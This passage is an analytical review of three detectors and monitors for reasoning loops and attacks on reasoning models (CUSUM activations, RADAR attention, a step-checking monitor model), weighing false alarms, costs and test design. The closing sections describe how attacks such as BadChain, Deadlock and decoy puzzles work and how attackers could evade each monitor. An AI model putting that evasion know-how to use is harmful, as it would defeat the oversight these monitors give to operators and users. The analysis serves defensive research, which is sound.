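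### Most alarms are false when loops are rare

About half the chains in each test set looped, but loops are much rarer in ordinary use. For the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen model, the detector caught 76% of loops and wrongly flagged 28% of normal chains. If 50 of 1,000 chains looped, it would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag 266 normal ones. Of its 304 alarms, 38 would be correct, or one in eight.

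A 5% loop rate is realistic for that model, which produced statement loops on 6.25% of a sample of graduate-level exam questions at a temperature of 0.6. Qwen3-8B looped on only 1.5%. At that rate, with the detector's 64% detection rate and 30% false alarm rate for Qwen3-8B, about 3% of alarms would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did not loop on any of the 200 sampled questions, so nearly every alarm on models like these would probably be false.

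At a 5% loop rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 28% to 4% for half the alarms to be correct. The false-alarm rate may already be lower than 28% on ordinary questions, but Duan and colleagues tested the detector only on LoopBench, which they designed to get models stuck.

False alarms matter less if the response is mild. Duan and colleagues inserted a sentence telling the model to conclude and answer, instead of stopping it. When they inserted it after a statement had appeared three times, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen model finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80% of cases. When they used the early alarm, it finished within that limit in 88%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, the figures were 70% and 74%.

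With 50 loops per model, those gains amount to four chains for one model and two for the other. Intervening once a sentence had appeared three times therefore achieved most of the benefit, and a program can count repeated sentences without access to activations. The high completion rates also suggest that loops are easier to escape than Duan and colleagues describe, at least when someone interrupts them from outside. But these rates measure only whether the model finished, not whether its answer was right.

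### Attention: RADAR

Zhang and colleagues' detector, RADAR, uses the model's attention to sort chains of thought into four states:

- **Direct answering:** the model reaches an answer without reconsidering anything.
- **Effective reflection:** it checks or corrects itself one to five times, makes progress, and answers.
- **Excessive reflection:** it reconsiders more than five times and adds little, although the wording varies.
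- **Persistent looping:** it repeats the same text until it reaches the output limit.

None of these states requires the answer to be correct. In training, each partial chain carries the label of the complete chain, so the classifier learns to predict how a chain will turn out.

RADAR calculates two measures of attention. Prompt attention share is the part of the current token's attention that goes to the prompt, averaged over the model's layers. Cross-context token similarity compares how the current token distributes its attention over the same words in the prompt and in the output. If $q_P(v)$ and $q_G(v)$ are the shares that word $v$ receives within the prompt and within the generated text, the similarity in one layer is

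$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |q_P(v) - q_G(v)|,$$

where the sum covers words that appear in both. Suppose that "boxes" and "Friday" receive 60% and 40% of the attention within the prompt, and 90% and 10% within the output. The similarity is 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7.

In the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen model, similarity averaged 0.81 for direct answering and 0.71 for effective reflection, but 0.39 for looping and 0.12 for excessive reflection. The measure works less well in GLM-4.7-Flash, where loops averaged 0.75, close to the values for normal reasoning. RADAR therefore combines the similarity with the trend in prompt attention share and the logarithm of the number of tokens written so far.

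### An error in the formula for prompt attention

The formula for prompt attention share seems to contain a mistake. As printed, it is

$$M_P(s) = \mathbb{E}_l\left[\sum_{j=p}^{s} A^{(l)}_{s,j}\right],$$

where $p$ is the length of the prompt, $s$ is the total length so far, and $A^{(l)}_{s,j}$ is the attention that the current token gives to token $j$ in layer $l$. The sum runs from the last token of the prompt to the current token, so it covers almost nothing but generated text. Yet Zhang and colleagues interpret a high value as more attention to the prompt.

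One reported result indicates that the measure is probably the prompt's share of attention rather than the generated text's. In GLM's loops, the measure reached 44.25 times the value expected from evenly spread attention after 4,000 generated tokens. With a 50-token prompt, the generated text would receive 98.8% of evenly spread attention, so its share could never reach even 1.02 times that value. The prompt would receive only 1.2%, so a 44-fold increase is possible and would put about 55% of attention on the prompt.

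The mistake hardly affects the classifier, because the two shares add up to almost 1 and swapping them only reverses the trend. It matters more for explaining loops. Zhang and colleagues write in one passage that looping models shift their attention towards recent output, and in another that GLM's loops stay strongly anchored to the prompt, so it is unclear which way attention usually moves as a loop forms.

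### How accurate and how early RADAR is

RADAR's micro-F1 score averaged 89.8%. Because each chain has one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, so RADAR identified the correct state about nine times in ten. The average for each model ranged from 84.3% to 93.8%.

Some of that success may come from recognising the type of prompt. The examples of excessive reflection came from RECUR. When RECUR prompts failed to cause loops in QwQ-32B and Qwen3.6-27B, RADAR classified none of the chains correctly and mostly labelled them excessive reflection. No RECUR prompt caused a loop in GLM, and RADAR labelled every chain excessive reflection, including the one about the candied apples, which fits the label. But in the detailed results, GLM's chains are counted as 100% correct and the similar ones from the other two models as 0% correct, which makes the overall average less reliable.

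The table shows the average number of tokens the models had generated when RADAR's combined probability for the two harmful states reached 50% or 90%. It covers only successful attacks.

| Attack | 50% probability | 90% probability | Repetition begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECUR | 75 | 1,911 | 994 |
| LoopLLM | 997 | 2,461 | 2,141 |
| Missing premises | 450 | 1,599 | 4,447 |

At a 50% threshold, the warning comes about 900 to 4,000 tokens before the repetition. An operator who waits for 90% gets no warning for two of the three attacks. In practice, the warning would often come later, because RADAR checks a chain only when its length reaches 256, 512, 1,024 tokens and so on. If the probability passes 50% just after the check at 1,024, RADAR does not respond until 2,048, when an average LoopLLM loop is about to start.

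The 50% threshold is also somewhat less accurate, correctly separating harmful from normal chains in 85% of cases on average, compared with 88% for the 90% threshold. Both figures come from the last scheduled check of each chain, so accuracy at the time of an early warning could be lower. Zhang and colleagues do not give a separate false-alarm rate for these warnings, and an operator would need that rate for a calculation like the one above.

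### Correcting the attention

When RADAR predicts a harmful state, it can adjust the model's attention in selected layers towards the pattern of normal reasoning, and it keeps doing so until the reasoning ends. This lowered the average loop rate under attack from 37.0% to 27.2%. It worked best against LoopLLM, where the loop rate fell from 34.4% to 12.8%. On missing-premise questions, the rate fell only from 60.8% to 52.8%. Accuracy on normal tasks fell by 0.8 points in one model and rose in the other four.

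The researchers changed the attention instead of only observing it, so this is better evidence that attention helps sustain loops than Duan and colleagues had. But they didn't compare these changes with random changes to attention, so any disturbance might have broken some of the loops.

Simpler methods did as well as RADAR or better on the one model where Zhang and colleagues compared them, a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters. RADAR reduced the model's loop rate from 56.0% to 40.0%. AUSteer, an existing method that adjusts activations, reduced it to 37.3% without lowering accuracy on normal tasks. A rule that forbids the model from repeating any three-token sequence reduced it to zero but lowered accuracy by 8 points. That rule prevents verbatim loops, but a model could still repeat the same reasoning in different words.

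### Text: a second model that checks each step

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, use a separate language model, the reasoning safety monitor, to read the chain of thought as it appears. Whenever the reasoning model completes a step, marked by a blank line, the monitor receives the original question and every step so far. It decides whether the latest step contains one of nine errors:

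- **Reading the question:** misinterpretation, a missed condition, or a wrong translation into symbols.
- **Working it out:** a logical fallacy, a calculation error, or an inconsistency.
- **Managing the process:** a loop, a departure from the goal, or a premature conclusion.

If the monitor finds an error, it quotes the faulty text, explains the problem and stops the reasoning model. The monitor is instructed not to count guesses or questions as errors, since useful reasoning contains many of both.

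On 450 faulty chains, Gemini 3 Flash located the first wrong step in 87.1% of cases, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in 83.6% and GPT-4o in 68.7%. Gemini correctly located 94% of loops when given the list of errors, but only 2% when given a general instruction to find errors. Apparently, it does not treat repetition as an error unless told to. Even with the list, it located only 42% of missed conditions.

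Gemini wrongly flagged two of 193 correct chains (1.04%). If it caught 94% of loops at that false-alarm rate, 1,000 chains with 50 loops would produce 47 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. This is far better than the one in eight for the activation detector, but the tests are not comparable. The correct chains were solutions to mathematics problems, and long, hesitant reasoning may cause more false alarms.

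### Stopping an attack without giving an answer

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the weakest of their four monitors at locating errors, as a monitor against live attacks. BadChain, which puts misleading worked examples in the prompt, made DeepSeek-V3.2 give a wrong answer in 78% of cases without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor also reduced the success rate of a second attack, which plants a wrong answer before the model starts to reason, from 30% to 3%. Results for a Qwen3 model were similar. Wang and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o raises false alarms.

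These rates count only wrong answers, so a monitor that stopped every chain would also reduce them to zero. The monitor stops the faulty chain without repairing it, so the user may get no answer.

The same applies to attacks that lengthen reasoning. The table gives token amplification on 100 common-sense questions.

| Model and attack | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, OverThink | 3.39× | 0.67× |
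| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Deadlock | 33.86× | 0.11× |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, OverThink | 29.74× | 0.26× |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Deadlock | 16.85× | 4.69× |

At 0.11×, the model wrote about a ninth of its normal output, so the monitor probably stopped it well before it could answer. An OverThink attacker therefore fails to increase the bill but may still deprive the user of an answer the model would eventually have given.

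The ratios also leave out the tokens the monitor reads. In Fan and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1's chains on defective school problems averaged 3,246 tokens in 54 steps, or about 60 tokens per step. A monitor that rereads the whole chain after each step would read about 60 × 54 × 55/2 = 89,100 tokens, not counting the question and the monitor's instructions. Discounts for repeated text would lower the price, but checking could still cost more than the reasoning.

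The delay is small because the monitor works in parallel. Under BadChain, DeepSeek-V3.2 took only 1.04 times as long as normal. Under the Deadlock Attack, the monitor cut the Llama-based model's time from more than 428 seconds to less than 4.

The worst case was a loop without blank lines. The monitor received the entire loop as a single step, began quoting it, and ran out of output tokens before finishing its report. The run took 50 seconds instead of 42. Wang and colleagues suggest dividing the text after a fixed number of tokens, which should prevent this.

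Wang and colleagues also suggest that loops and departures from the goal strongly indicate an attack, because both were almost absent from the ordinary errors they collected. But LoopBench shows that reasoning models can loop without being attacked, so a loop doesn't prove tampering.

### Comparing the detectors

| | Activations (CUSUM) | Attention (RADAR) | Text (separate monitor) |
|---|---|---|---|
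| Access required | Activations in the last layer | Attention in every layer, and control over it for the correction | The full chain of thought |
| Extra work | One simple score per sentence | Measurements every 32 tokens, plus the correction if needed | A call to a second model at every step |
| Warning before repetition | 1,306 to 1,872 tokens on average | About 900 to 4,000 tokens on average at 50%, less with scheduled checks | None by design, since it reports a step only after the model has written it |
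| False alarms | 24% to 34% | No separate rate | 1% with Gemini 3 Flash on 193 mathematics solutions |
| Tested against an informed attacker | No | No | No |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all three, and so can the providers of closed models. Customers of those providers cannot use them without the raw chain of thought. A customer could give the monitor a summary of the reasoning instead, but the summary may leave out the repetition.

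*Beyond Content Safety* claims in its abstract that the monitor resists attackers who adapt to it, but leaves this open for further study in its limitations section. The tests used existing attacks, whose designers were not trying to evade the monitor. The paper's threat model also assumes that the attacker has no direct access to the monitor. But the monitor reads whatever the reasoning model copies from a web page, so an attacker could still reach it through text on the page.

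The monitor is probably weak against coherent puzzles, since GPT-4o caught hardly any of the ReasoningBomb puzzles when Liu and colleagues used it as an output filter. Their filter was simpler and lacked the list of nine errors, so the monitor might do better. The monitor might also do better on a decoy problem in a web page, because it can compare each step with what the user asked. If the puzzle is itself the user's question, that comparison would show no departure from the goal, however long the model works on it.

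A decoy problem would probably also get past the activation detector, which responds to the signs that precede a statement loop, because a model can make steady progress through a long calculation without showing them. Zhang and colleagues did not test RADAR on decoys, and a steady calculation might look like direct answering. Attackers targeting an open-weight model could also run either detector on their own copy and keep only the prompts that do not set it off.
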